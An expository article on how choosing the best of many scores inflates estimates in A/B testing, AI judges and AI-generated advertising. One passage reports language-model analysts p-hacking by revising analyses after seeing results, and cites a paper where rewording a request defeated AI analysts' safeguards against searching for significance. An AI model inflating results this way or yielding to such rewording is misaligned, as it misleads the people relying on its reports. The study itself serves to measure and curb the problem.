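The same problem arises without a language model. Suppose the meal-kit company fits an outcome model to past data to find the most profitable discount for each customer. It sends each customer the discount with the highest predicted profit and adds up those predictions to forecast the total gain. The chosen discount is often one whose profit the model overestimates, and the forecast includes the same overestimate.

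*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that fitted a model, used it to improve decisions and reported the gain. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the gain, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

To see how large the error could be, the researchers simulated a system that assigns refugees to 43 places in the United States to increase employment. In their simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and the place but not on the combination, so no reassignment could raise overall employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more. The method used in earlier research estimated an employment gain of around 60%, although the true gain was zero.

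A common precaution is to split the data, then fit one model to choose decisions and another to evaluate them. This works if the models' errors are only random noise, because the second model is unlikely to repeat the first one's overestimates. But two models of the same type can share systematic errors even when they are trained on data from different customers.

Bastani and colleagues prove this with two examples. In the first, the model is too simple. For the meal-kit company, suppose profit per customer rises steadily from zero with no discount to $1 with an $18 discount, then falls to zero at $20. A straight line through zero, fitted to plentiful data on discounts of every size, predicts 95 cents at $20, so the company chooses a $20 discount and earns nothing. A second line fitted to another large sample would be almost identical and would confirm the false forecast.

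In the second example, the model could represent the truth but uses regularisation, which makes estimates more stable by pulling them towards zero. Suppose almost all past customers received offer B, and loyal customers spent more whichever offer they got. With so few customers on offer A, the data make it hard to tell whether loyalty raises spending in general or only under offer B. The regularised model attributes half the effect to offer B. It therefore recommends B for customers of above-average loyalty and A for the rest, and predicts a gain where there is none. If one standard deviation of loyalty raises spending by $10, the false gain is about $2 per customer. A model fitted to separate data would predict almost the same gain, because regularisation splits the effect in much the same way in every large sample.

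If the company assigned past offers at random with known probabilities, it can evaluate a new policy without relying on predictions. Inverse probability weighting uses only the customers who happened to receive the offer that the new policy would choose, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to receive it. The method needs data that played no part in choosing the policy. Its estimates are very noisy when there are many possible offers, because few customers will have received the one the policy would choose.

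Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, whose refugee-matching method Bastani and colleagues criticised, have since made this check on real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). When they repeated their original analysis, the model predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points from 33.7%. Three estimates that also used observed outcomes put the gain between 9.6 and 14.2 points, though two of the confidence intervals included zero. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the curse because they pulled extreme predictions towards the average. The simulation shows that the method can produce a large estimated gain when there is none, but the refugee data suggest that this gain was real, although its size remains uncertain.

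### Using cheap evaluators only for screening

An evaluator that is too inaccurate to pick the best candidate can still help a firm decide which candidates to test. Suppose the meal-kit company has 1,000 drafts and 250,000 recipients. It can adopt the draft an AI judge rates highest, or send each of the judge's 50 top-rated drafts to 5,000 people and adopt the one with the most clicks. The table shows approximate results under the normal model, with the same spread of true click rates as before. The units are standard deviations of true click rate above the average draft.

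| Correlation between judge's scores and true click rates | Adopt the judge's favourite | Test the judge's top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.97 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 2.36 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.66 |

A live test of 50 random drafts produces a winner with a value of 1.84, which is better than the draft the judge ranks highest when the correlation is 0.3. If the same judge chooses the 50 drafts to test, the winner's value rises to 2.36. To do as well with random drafts, the company would need more than five times as many recipients. A judge with no skill does no harm at this stage, because its shortlist is no worse than a random one. But if the judge's errors lead it to rank bad drafts highly, the result suffers, because the live test cannot recover the good drafts left off the shortlist.

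The company therefore needs to know how well the judge's scores predict clicks for drafts from its own generator, which it can estimate by including some randomly chosen drafts in its live tests. Testing only the judge's favourites would not show whether the judge had rejected better drafts. One test of 50 random drafts would estimate a correlation of 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.17, so the company would have to combine several tests. Dooskin also recommends screening with AI judges, but neither that paper nor the one by Persson and colleagues measures how much traffic this would save.

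Persson and colleagues also suggest how to decide how many real customers to include when a firm already has a simulated estimate for a new version. The firm chooses the size of a small live test, or pilot, that minimises

expected loss = n × (cost per pilot customer) + P × (loss per customer from a wrong launch) × (chance of a serious error)

where n is the number of customers in the pilot and P is the number who would receive the new version. A serious error means that the combined simulated and live estimate is wrong by more than an amount the firm sets in advance. A minor rewording of an offer that the company has tested many times might need no pilot at all. A new pricing scheme for every subscriber could justify a full A/B test, with the simulation used only to suggest ideas.

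## Early stopping, many metrics and repeated analysis in A/B tests

A live A/B test avoids the errors of AI judges and simulated customers because real customers produce the scores. But the optimizer's curse can still occur, even when a firm tests only one candidate. If the firm looks at the results before deciding when to stop, which metric to report or how to analyse the data, it is choosing the best of many scores for that candidate, and that score is likely to be inflated by luck.

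### Significance, power and false positives

Suppose the meal-kit company tests a new email against its current one, which has a click rate of 4.0%. It sends each version to 25,000 people, 2,500 a day for ten days. If the emails are equally good, the difference between their measured click rates has a standard deviation of about 0.18 percentage points, and it exceeds 0.35 points in either direction only 5% of the time. The company calls a difference that large statistically significant, so the test has a *significance level* of 5%.

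A *false positive* is a significant result when there is no true difference. Half of all false positives favour the new email, so the chance of a false win is 2.5%. *Power* is the chance of a significant result when there is a true difference. If the new email's true click rate is 4.5%, this test has 80% power, so it misses the improvement one time in five. Testing software usually reports a *p-value*, the chance that two equally good emails would differ by at least as much as these two did. A result with a p-value below 0.05 is significant at the 5% level.

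These percentages apply to one comparison, on a metric and at a time that the company chose in advance.

### Peeking

The company could instead check the results every evening and stop as soon as they are significant. This is called peeking, and each look is another opportunity for a random difference to appear significant. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14% with five equally spaced looks, about 19% with ten, and about 37% with a hundred. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% expected from five tests on separate groups of people, because each look includes all the earlier data and so successive results tend to agree.

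Peeking also exaggerates real gains. After the first day, with 2,500 recipients per email, a difference has to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant. If the true gain is 0.5 points and the company stops that evening because it sees a significant gain, it will have measured more than twice the true gain.

Johari and colleagues proposed a solution in *Always Valid Inference* (2015), and a version for practitioners followed in 2017. An always-valid p-value keeps its meaning whenever the user stops. If there is no true difference, then for any stopping rule,

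chance that the p-value is below α when the test stops ≤ α

One way to construct such a p-value is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each result comes in, that the two emails differ. If they don't differ, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the betting continues. The company can therefore check the results as often as it likes and declare a difference once the gambler has $20. The p-value is one divided by the gambler's highest wealth so far.

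In exchange for this freedom, a standard version of the method, tuned to work best at the planned sample size, requires a difference of about 3.0 standard deviations at that point instead of 1.96. Its confidence intervals are therefore about 55% wider for the same data. To keep 80% power for a gain of half a point, the company would have to plan for roughly 60% more recipients. But it would often stop early, and if the true gain were a full point, it would typically need about 9,000 recipients per email instead of 25,000.

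A firm that needs to check its results only a few times can manage with fewer extra recipients. If it plans five equally spaced checks and declares a difference only when the p-value at one of them is below about 0.016, the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. Reaching 80% power then takes at most about 23% more recipients than a test analyzed once, at the end.

Some commercial platforms now let firms check results continuously during a test. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Adobe's system, which displays a continually updated interval. In large samples, there is about a 95% chance that the interval contains the true difference at every point in the test. Optimizely introduced sequential testing in 2015 and advertises it as giving both speed and accuracy with "no need to compromise", although the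 intervals are wider than in an ordinary test. That trade-off is usually a good one for a firm whose staff would otherwise peek at an ordinary test.

### Many metrics

A firm that waits until the end of the test can still choose among metrics. If a new email has no effect and the firm checks 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance that at least one metric shows a false improvement is 40%. Real metrics overlap, since people who stay longer on a site also view more pages, so both chances are usually lower.

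The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of metrics. With 20 metrics, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive is at most 5%. But in the email test, this correction reduces the power to detect a half-point gain from 80% to 41%. Choosing one metric in advance to base the decision on avoids that loss. Monitoring many guardrail metrics, which a firm checks only for harm, also raises the chance of a false alarm.

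The size of the problem depends on what the firm claims. In the best-known warning about this practice, the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued in 2011 that undisclosed flexibility "allows presenting anything as significant". *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) discusses that warning and distinguishes a claim about one result from a joint claim about all of them. If the company asks only whether clicks rose, the error rate for that question is still 5%, however many other metrics it records. The 64% rate applies if it asks whether any metric changed. A firm that launches an email whenever any metric improves is acting on the second question, even if its report mentions only one metric.

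### Choosing the analysis afterwards, and AI analysts

Even with one metric and a fixed end date, an analyst can try different groups of customers or different statistical models. If the new email has no effect, the chance of a significant result in at least one of ten separate customer groups is 40%. The analyst may then find a plausible explanation for why the email works on, say, former customers in rural areas.

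Adjusting for customers' histories is easier to justify. Some people click on almost every email, and if more of them happen to receive the new version, it looks better than it is. Taking past clicks into account reduces this noise, and doesn't bias the result if the company chooses the adjustment before seeing the outcomes. But there are thousands of possible adjustments, and an AI analyst can try many of them in an afternoon.

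In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models report experiments when they can revise their analysis after seeing the results. They took real databases, such as Amazon reviews and ratings on a beer website, and randomly labelled items as treated or untreated without changing anything, so the true effect was zero. Eleven models each analysed 240 of these experiments. Each model had ten rounds to revise its adjustment and saw the estimated effect and p-value every time. It then told an imaginary product team whether the effect was significant.

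The models reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments, depending on the model. In a second arrangement, called Lock Before Reveal, the data arrived in ten batches, and the model had to commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes. It could use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches but not to revise earlier ones, and the final estimate averaged all ten. The rate under this arrangement was 5.4% to 7.9%.

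The models could search in both arrangements, so the order of events explains the difference. When the researchers applied each analysis from the locked runs to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the false-positive rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

The paper describes the search as doubling the expected false-positive rate of 5%. However, the models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any outcomes, already had an average rate of 7.5%. Searching raised this by about half, to 11.1%, while locking the analysis brought it to 6.8%. Ten independent tests would have produced a rate of 40%, but the increase was smaller because ten adjustments to the same data give similar answers. In a larger check with 2,000 random assignments, intervals from locked analyses missed the true effect about 5% of the time, as intended. Reporting the most misleading of ten analyses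 raised this to about 8%.

Locking did not waste data. In experiments with a real effect, the researchers' full system produced intervals 13% to 17% narrower than those with no adjustment. The usual safe method, which uses some data for the search and estimates the effect from the rest, produced intervals 2% to 7% wider than those with no adjustment.

The study had no human analysts, so it can't show whether AI models search more recklessly than people. These models were also not trying to find an effect. He and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper from Stanford in which rewording the request was enough to defeat AI analysts' safeguards against searching for statistically significant results. A manager who wants a positive result could therefore get a higher false-positive rate than this experiment did.

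### How many declared wins are false

A 2.5% chance of a false win does not mean that only 2.5% of wins are false. Suppose the company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help and 900 have no effect. With 80% power it detects 80 of the good ones. It also gets false wins from 2.5% of the other 900, or about 22. So 22 of its 102 declared wins, or 22%, are false. In general,

false-positive risk = f × (1 − s) / (f × (1 − s) + w × s)

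where s is the share of ideas that help, f is the chance of a false win and w is the power. As Analytics Toolkit's *False Positive Risk in A/B Testing* explains, some of the literature calls this quantity the false discovery rate.

The table compares the risk for a test with one look and the same test with ten. Looking ten times raises the chance of a false win to almost 10% and the power to about 86%.

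| Ideas that really help | False share of wins, one look | False share of wins, ten looks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 85% |
| 8% | 26% | 56% |
| 10% | 22% | 50% |
| 20% | 11% | 31% |
| 33% | 6% | 19% |

Published success rates cover most of this range. Kohavi and Deng (2022) collected figures from about 8% to 33%, with a median of 10%. The 2% row could apply to a firm that replaces its staff's ideas with many more, weaker AI-generated ones. If many of the failures are harmful rather than merely useless, fewer will win by luck, and the risk will be lower than in the table.

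A firm cannot observe its success rate directly, because its record of wins includes the false ones. Kohavi and Chen (2024) offer several ways to estimate the true rate from the observed one and apply them to data from Expedia and Optimizely. The formula above gives a simple version:

true success rate = (observed win rate − f) / (w − f)

If 10% of a firm's tests produce a win, about 9.7% of its ideas really help. If only 5% of tests produce a win, 3.2% of its ideas really help, and nearly half the wins are false.

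Convert's *Type I Error (False Positive)* quotes Kohavi's advice to lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005, repeat tests that give borderline results and combine the data. In the example with a 10% success rate, the lower threshold would cut the share of wins that are false from 22% to about 4%. But the email test would then miss 50% of half-point gains instead of 20%, and restoring 80% power would take 70% more recipients. As a compromise, Kohavi and Chen propose extending only some tests, which they say reduces false positives and increases power with a small increase in running time.

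Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform with three statistical methods. They estimated that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false, as were 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level. They attribute these rates mainly to the large share of tested changes, about 70%, that had no effect. With that share, about 13% of results significant at the 5% level would be false even if the tests had 80% power.

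### Do firms really peek?

Researchers disagree about how often firms stop tests because of the p-value, which is a form of *p-hacking* (adjusting the data collection or analysis until the result is significant). *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) studied 2,101 experiments that began on Optimizely in April 2014, before the platform introduced sequential testing. The platform's dashboard showed each version's "chance to beat the baseline" and by default labelled a version a winner when that chance reached 95%.

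The researchers had daily records, so they could compare tests just below a threshold with tests just above it. Two tests at 89.4% and 89.6% are almost identical, but the dashboard rounded one to 89% and the other to 90%. If more experimenters stopped when they saw 90%, the displayed number had probably influenced them. The researchers estimated that 57% of experimenters whose tests came close to this threshold stopped because of it, and that this raised the share of their significant results that were false from 33% to 42%. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, a version of the paper dated December 2018, changed these estimates to 73% and a rise from 33% to 40%.

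The evidence for a jump at 90% depends on how wide a range around the threshold the analysis includes. The researchers tried 15 widths and two statistical models. At nine of the widths, one of the models found a jump at the 10% significance level, but the two models never both found one at the same width. The researchers argue that this is to be expected because the simpler model suits narrow ranges and the more flexible one suits wide ranges. They also reported the results for every combination of width and model. Still, because the jump appears in only some of the analyses, the evidence for it is weaker than the 57% or 73% suggests. The researchers also measured clicks anywhere on the page, Optimizely's default metric, without knowing whether the experimenters cared about it.

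Miller and Hosanagar found the opposite in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, a study of 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform. If many firms stopped their tests as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, unusually many final p-values would be just below 0.05. They found essentially no evidence of this, either for each test's chosen metric or across more than 16,000 p-values for all metrics.

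An earlier draft, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), estimates how much peeking the method could have missed. The researchers simulated firms that check results once a day and stop at the first significant one. If firms had intended to do this in 30% of the experiments, the method would have detected it at least 95% of the time. The detection rate fell to 76% if they intended it in 20% of experiments, and to about 20% if they intended it in 10%. The method would therefore almost certainly have detected peeking on the scale that Berman, Pekelis and colleagues reported, but it might have missed occasional peeking.

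Both studies could be right about their own platforms. According to the draft, Optimizely had a free tier during part of the period, while every firm on the second platform paid. Most firms on the second platform were measuring purchases, which are rarer than clicks and so reach significance less easily. A false win on purchases also costs more. Neither study supports a single rate of peeking for all firms, but a firm can check its own records for a cluster of p-values just below its significance threshold.

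### Testing a continuous stream of candidates

A firm testing AI-generated drafts may never have a complete list of them, because new drafts arrive while others are still being tested, and the generator may write the next ones in response to the latest results. If the firm wants at most a 5% chance of even one false win among 1,000 drafts, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00005 for each draft.

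A less strict goal is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among all significant results. Spotify's *What is a False Discovery Rate?* gives an example in which the rate is controlled at 5%, so about one of 20 significant results should be false. The main difference from the false-positive risk above is that the firm sets this rate in advance and adjusts its tests to meet it. The standard method ranks the p-values from all the tests together, so the firm can't apply it until the last test ends.

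Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Experimentation*, adapt a method that needs no complete list. Each new draft gets its own significance level when it joins:

level for draft c = 0.05 × γ(c) × (D + 1)

D is the number of wins the firm has already declared, and the weights γ(1), γ(2), … sum to at most one. Each draft gets its own imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that the draft beats the current version. The firm declares a win when the gambler's wealth reaches $1 divided by the draft's level.

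This works because a useless draft wins with a probability of at most 0.05 × γ(c) × (D + 1). If it wins, there are at least D + 1 wins in total, so it adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share. Its expected contribution is therefore at most 0.05 × γ(c), and the expected contributions of all drafts add up to at most 5%.

Suppose the company expects up to 1,000 drafts and gives each a weight of 1/1,000. The first draft's gambler needs $20,000 to win, compared with $20 in a single test. After 49 wins, a new draft's gambler needs only $400. When a draft really is better, its gambler's wealth tends to grow by a steady percentage per recipient, so reaching $20,000 takes about 3.3 times as many recipients as reaching $20, and reaching $400 takes twice as many. A better draft therefore needs fewer recipients to win if many earlier drafts have won.

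The firm may add or remove drafts at any time, as long as those decisions depend only on past data. A language model can therefore learn from the results, as in directed search, without invalidating the tests. Each draft's evidence comes only from people who saw it or the current version while that draft was running, so chance results from an earlier draft don't carry over to a new one. However, the 5% limit applies to the whole set of declared wins. If the firm adopts only the win with the highest measured gain, that measurement is still likely to be higher than the true gain.

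Sandoval and colleagues tried the method on simulations built from the Upworthy headline tests. The simulations covered an average of 634 headlines and images a month over 18 months, with at most ten running at once. The false discovery rate stayed below 5%, while versions without the correction had rates about ten times as high. The method made about 1,900 true discoveries, within 30% of what a procedure that knew the true effects could find, and 12% more than a version that didn't give later drafts credit for earlier wins. The simulation treated each headline's historical click rate as its true rate, although those rates include sampling noise, so it probably contained more large effects than the real headlines did. This would have made discoveries easier.

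## Choosing among AI-generated advertisements

An advertiser can use a language model to write variants of an advertisement and a predictor trained on past tests to rank them. A live test then shifts traffic towards the best performers until one runs for the rest of the campaign. The score is usually opens or clicks, but the advertiser wants sales that would not have happened without the advertisement.

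### What Meta automates

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers much of this process in a service called Advantage+. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some text and images, and Meta's system then decides who sees which version, where and at what price. A campaign counts as fully automated only if the advertiser leaves the division of the budget, the audience and the placement entirely to Meta. When Meta launched the service for online shops in 2022, it could already test up to 150 combinations of text and images.

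Meta has since automated more of the writing and design. Hale reported in June 2026 that advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance (*Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). In October, Meta presented a studio in which marketers can generate versions of one video with different lengths, captions or endings (MediaPost, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*, 2026).

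### Thompson sampling

An ordinary A/B test splits traffic equally among the versions until the test ends, so in a test of 50 emails, 98% of recipients get a version that the firm will discard. Thompson sampling reduces this percentage by sending each version to a share of the next batch equal to its probability of being the best, given the results so far.

Suppose the meal-kit company starts by treating every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n people receive an email and c of them click, the plausible values of its true click rate follow a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1, a curve that peaks at c/n and narrows as n grows. A computer draws one random click rate from each email's curve, records which email has the highest draw, and repeats this many times.

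Suppose three emails each go to 1,000 people and get 50, 40 and 30 clicks. The first has the highest draw roughly 85% of the time, the second 14% and the third 1%, so about 2,550 of the next 3,000 recipients get the first email, 420 the second and 30 the third. The company then updates the curves and repeats the process.

The winner ends up with more data than it would under an equal split, so its score is more precise. But a good email that was unlucky in the first batch has few chances to recover. Combining the batches can also mislead if conditions change. If everyone clicks more on the second day, the leader's overall click rate rises more than the others' because it got most of that day's traffic.

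### Meta's test of 50 emails

Lee and colleagues trained their predictor on one advertiser's past A/B tests. They compared versions only within the same test, because response rates also depend on the audience and the season. The predictor gives each version a score, and the predicted chance that version A beats version B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

For each human-written email, a language model wrote five variants and the predictor ranked them. The language model then analysed the ranking and wrote five more, and the predictor ranked all ten. The researchers ran this process many times and passed the top variant from each run to human reviewers.

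They stopped after one round of refinement because more rounds seemed to make the text worse. To check this, they scored refined advertisements with a second predictor, trained on different past tests. The table shows the average gain over unrefined drafts.

| Scored by | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that guided the writing | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
| Independent predictor | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

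According to the independent predictor, a typical advertisement would beat an unrefined one about 59% of the time after one round of refinement and 54% after three. The later rounds probably exploited errors in the first predictor, as other refinement loops do. But the independent predictor is the same kind of model, so it may share some of those errors.

The researchers then ran three live campaigns, each with its own engagement metric. The main campaign was a promotional email, measured by its open rate.

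| Campaign | AI versions | Human versions | Recipients | Best AI version's lead over best human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional email | 40 | 10 | 5.1 million | 45.1% |
| Push notification | 10 | 3 | 2.7 million | 46.7% |
| Second promotional email | 25 | 7 | 2.1 million | 36.2% |

In the main campaign, the six best emails were all AI versions. Choosing by the predictor alone would have missed the winner, which it ranked 19th. The email it ranked first came 43rd, and none of the AI versions in its top ten beat the best human email.

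Lee and colleagues argue that the predictor is still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because its top 30 included five of the six emails that beat the best human one. This is weak evidence, since 30 emails picked at random would include at least five of the six 22% of the time. But the live test may understate the predictor's value, because each AI version was the one the predictor had scored highest out of ten drafts, and the test left out the other nine.

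Thompson sampling mainly reduced the number of opens lost during the test. In a simulation based on the main campaign, with 100,000 emails sent, both Thompson sampling and an equal split always found a version that beat the best human one. Compared with sending everyone the best version, the equal split lost opens equal to 44.2% of what an average human email would have received, and Thompson sampling lost 15.6%. The simulation treated the observed open rates as the true ones, so it probably made the winner somewhat easier to find than it really was.

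### What the 45% lead measures

Sampling noise explains little of the 45.1% lead. The main campaign's first batch was split equally among the versions, so each version went to about 34,000 people in it if the campaign's three batches were the same size. Lee and colleagues do not publish the open rate, but if it was about 20%, the standard error of each version's rate was about 1% of that rate. The best performer among 40 equally good emails would then appear only about 2.3% better than it was, or about 8% better if the open rate was 2%.

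The lead also comes from comparing the best of 40 AI versions with the best of ten human ones. Ten AI versions picked at random would have included the overall winner only a quarter of the time, so an equal comparison would usually have produced a smaller lead. But 85% of the time, they would have included at least one of the six AI emails that beat the best human version, so the AI versions would probably still have won.

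The AI versions' advantage seems to come from their variety. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human version, and at least two of those were human, so at most half the AI versions did. The simulation results imply that the best human email was about 2% better than the average human one. Under the normal model, 30 more human emails that varied as little as the first ten would have raised the best human result by less than 1%. Writers asked for 40 very different approaches might have done better, but the study did not test this. The AI process also started from human-written emails and included human review, so the study did not compare AI with people working separately.

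The larger uncertainty is whether the extra opens led to more conversions, such as purchases. Lee and colleagues did not report conversions, which they describe as noisier and slower to arrive. Suppose an email goes to 1,000 people, 200 open it and ten of those buy, a rate of 5%. A version with 45% more opens would have 290 readers, but it would sell less if fewer than 3.4% of them bought. A misleading subject line could easily raise opens while lowering the purchase rate that much.

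### Text trained on clicks and images chosen by AI

A 45% lead for one winner is weak evidence of how much AI improves advertisements on average. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, measured an average gain at Meta. They collected past advertisements that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which text got the higher click rate. They then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write text that the reward model scored highly, penalizing it for excessive length and for moving too far from its original style.

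For ten weeks from February 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated good advertisements. AdLlama raised advertisers' click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The gain could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 13%. But unlike the email result, this estimate does not come from picking the best of many versions, because it compares the two models across all their advertisers.

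Better text may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from. Jiang and colleagues state that click rate is a proxy for the real goal, purchases per view, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

*Creative4U* (2025) describes a selector for product images on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Given two images, the product's title and popular searches, an AI model explains which image shoppers are more likely to click. Human annotators had judged which image in each test pair would get more clicks, and the model's choice matched theirs in 79.1% of pairs, compared with 75.1% for the best of four other methods. These figures do not measure how well the model predicted actual clicks.

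To save comparisons, Taobao first compares each new image with the product's current one and keeps only the winners, about 12%. It then compares the winners with one another. For 100 images, this takes about 166 comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

The researchers also ran month-long live tests, in which the selector chose ten images for each set of advertisements. The table shows the selector's gains over random choice.

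| Taobao's live ranking system | Click rate | Revenue per thousand views | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 7.07% | 6.92% | 2.48% |
| On | 3.75% | 3.86% | 1.69% |

The gains are about half as large when Taobao's usual system ranks the images again before showing them, presumably because that system already avoids many weak ones. *Creative4U* gives no confidence intervals and does not define conversion rate, which usually means purchases per click. If the term has that meaning here, purchases per view rose by about 5.5% with the ranking system on, and the extra clicks were at least as likely to lead to purchases as the old ones. This is better evidence of value than clicks alone, but some of the buyers might have bought the product anyway.

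### From clicks to sales the advertisement caused

The closer a metric is to profit, the better it reflects what the advertiser wants, but the harder it is to measure. *Advertising Measurement* gives an example in which $10 buys 1,000 views, three clicks and one purchase. At those rates, an A/B test with 80% power needs about 550,000 views per advertisement to detect a 10% difference in clicks, and about 1.65 million to detect a 10% difference in purchases.

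A count of purchases includes those by people who would have bought without seeing the advertisement. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives an example in which showing an advertisement to one person costs half a cent and each extra customer brings $30 of profit, so the advertisement breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Suppose that 1% of people would buy without the advertisement, but the platform shows it to people for whom that figure is 1.1%. Even if the advertisement persuaded nobody, its viewers would make one more purchase per 1,000 people than everyone else, which is six times the break-even rate.

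A randomised test with a group that sees no advertisement solves this problem, but the results are extremely noisy. Lewis and Rao studied 25 such experiments, covering $2.8 million of advertising by American retailers and financial firms. In their typical retail case, a campaign costs 14 cents per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so a 25% return requires 35 cents of extra sales per person. But purchases over two weeks average $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

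With two million people, half of whom see the campaign, the 95% confidence interval for that 25% return would run from about −49% to 99%. With 200,000 people, the experiment would fail to detect any effect 74% of the time. When it did detect one, the measured effect would be at least 55 cents, more than one and a half times the true effect of 35 cents.

The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. A World Bank blog post about it notes that only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a return of 0% from one of 50%. The findings may not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales can be less volatile relative to the effect of advertising.

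Choosing between advertisements is harder still, because the difference between two effects is usually smaller than either effect. If one advertisement causes 35 cents of sales per person and another causes 42, a test with 80% power to tell them apart needs about 18 million people for each advertisement.

Suppose a retailer tests 40 advertisements on 100,000 people each, and the advertisements' true effects on sales per person vary with a standard deviation of 7 cents. The shrinkage factor is 0.08. Under the normal model, the winner will appear to raise sales by 53 cents more per person than the average advertisement, but the true difference will be about 4 cents.

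This is a good reason to choose by clicks. If click rates have almost no sampling noise, the retailer will choose better advertisements by clicks than by measured sales when the correlation between click rates and caused sales is above 0.28 (the square root of 0.08). If the correlation is lower, choosing by clicks is worse, and the retailer would need far more sales data to find that out.

### When each version reaches different people

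When the meal-kit company tests emails, it decides at random who gets which version. On an advertising platform, random assignment only determines which version a person is eligible to see. The platform's algorithm then chooses which eligible people see it, based partly on how likely they are to respond to that version. Different advertisements therefore reach different kinds of people even during a test, which is called divergent delivery.

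In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) describe a 2018 test in which Facebook showed different recruitment advertisements for the city of Detroit to different proportions of men and women. All the advertisements had the same target audience, adults aged 18 to 40 near the city. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for patrol officers. For two unrelated public service advertisements, the shares were 57.0% and 50.8%. These gaps are modest, but Braun and Schwartz argue that the algorithm relies more on traits that advertisers cannot see.

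Divergent delivery, in which the algorithm shows each advertisement to a different mix of users, can make the worse advertisement win. In one hypothetical example, advertisement A has a larger effect than B on both types of user. B still wins the test because the algorithm shows it mostly to type 2 users, who respond more to either advertisement.

| Advertisement | Effect on type 1 | Effect on type 2 | Share of viewers who are type 2 | Average effect |
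|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| B | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

A larger test would only make the advertiser more confident in B. Adding a group that sees no advertisement would not help with the choice either, because it would measure A's effect on A's viewers and B's effect on B's viewers, who would still be different people. If the advertiser then used B's message on posters or in emails, where no algorithm picks the audience, it would do worse than with A's.

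### The platforms' case

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Meta employees, confirms that the pattern is widespread but argues that it is intentional. An advertiser who plans to run the winning ad on Meta wants to know how each version performs with Meta's usual targeting, which includes finding the right audience for each version.

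Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests and compared the versions' audiences on 86 characteristics, most of them numbers that Meta uses internally to summarise users' interests and behaviour. About 25% of the differences were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce 5%. They also examined 3,204 "lift" tests, which compare people eligible to see a campaign with a random group that Meta prevents from seeing it. Only 5% of the differences in those tests were significant.

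An advertiser who wants to compare only the content of ads can make their audiences more alike. Burtch and colleagues recommend giving every version the same budget, bids, schedule, audience and manually chosen placement, and asking Meta to reach as many people as possible rather than to find likely buyers. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments, took similar precautions and also aimed to reach nearly everyone in its chosen audience.

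Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in the only three tests from the large sample that met all their strictest conditions, in 17 older tests or in one designed for the purpose. This partly answers Braun and Schwartz's concern about hidden traits, because Meta's internal numbers capture most of what its targeting uses. But 21 tests are few, and outside advertisers can check only age and gender. A test that seeks the widest reach also shows the advertisements to a different audience than a normal sales campaign would, so its winner may not be the best choice for that campaign.

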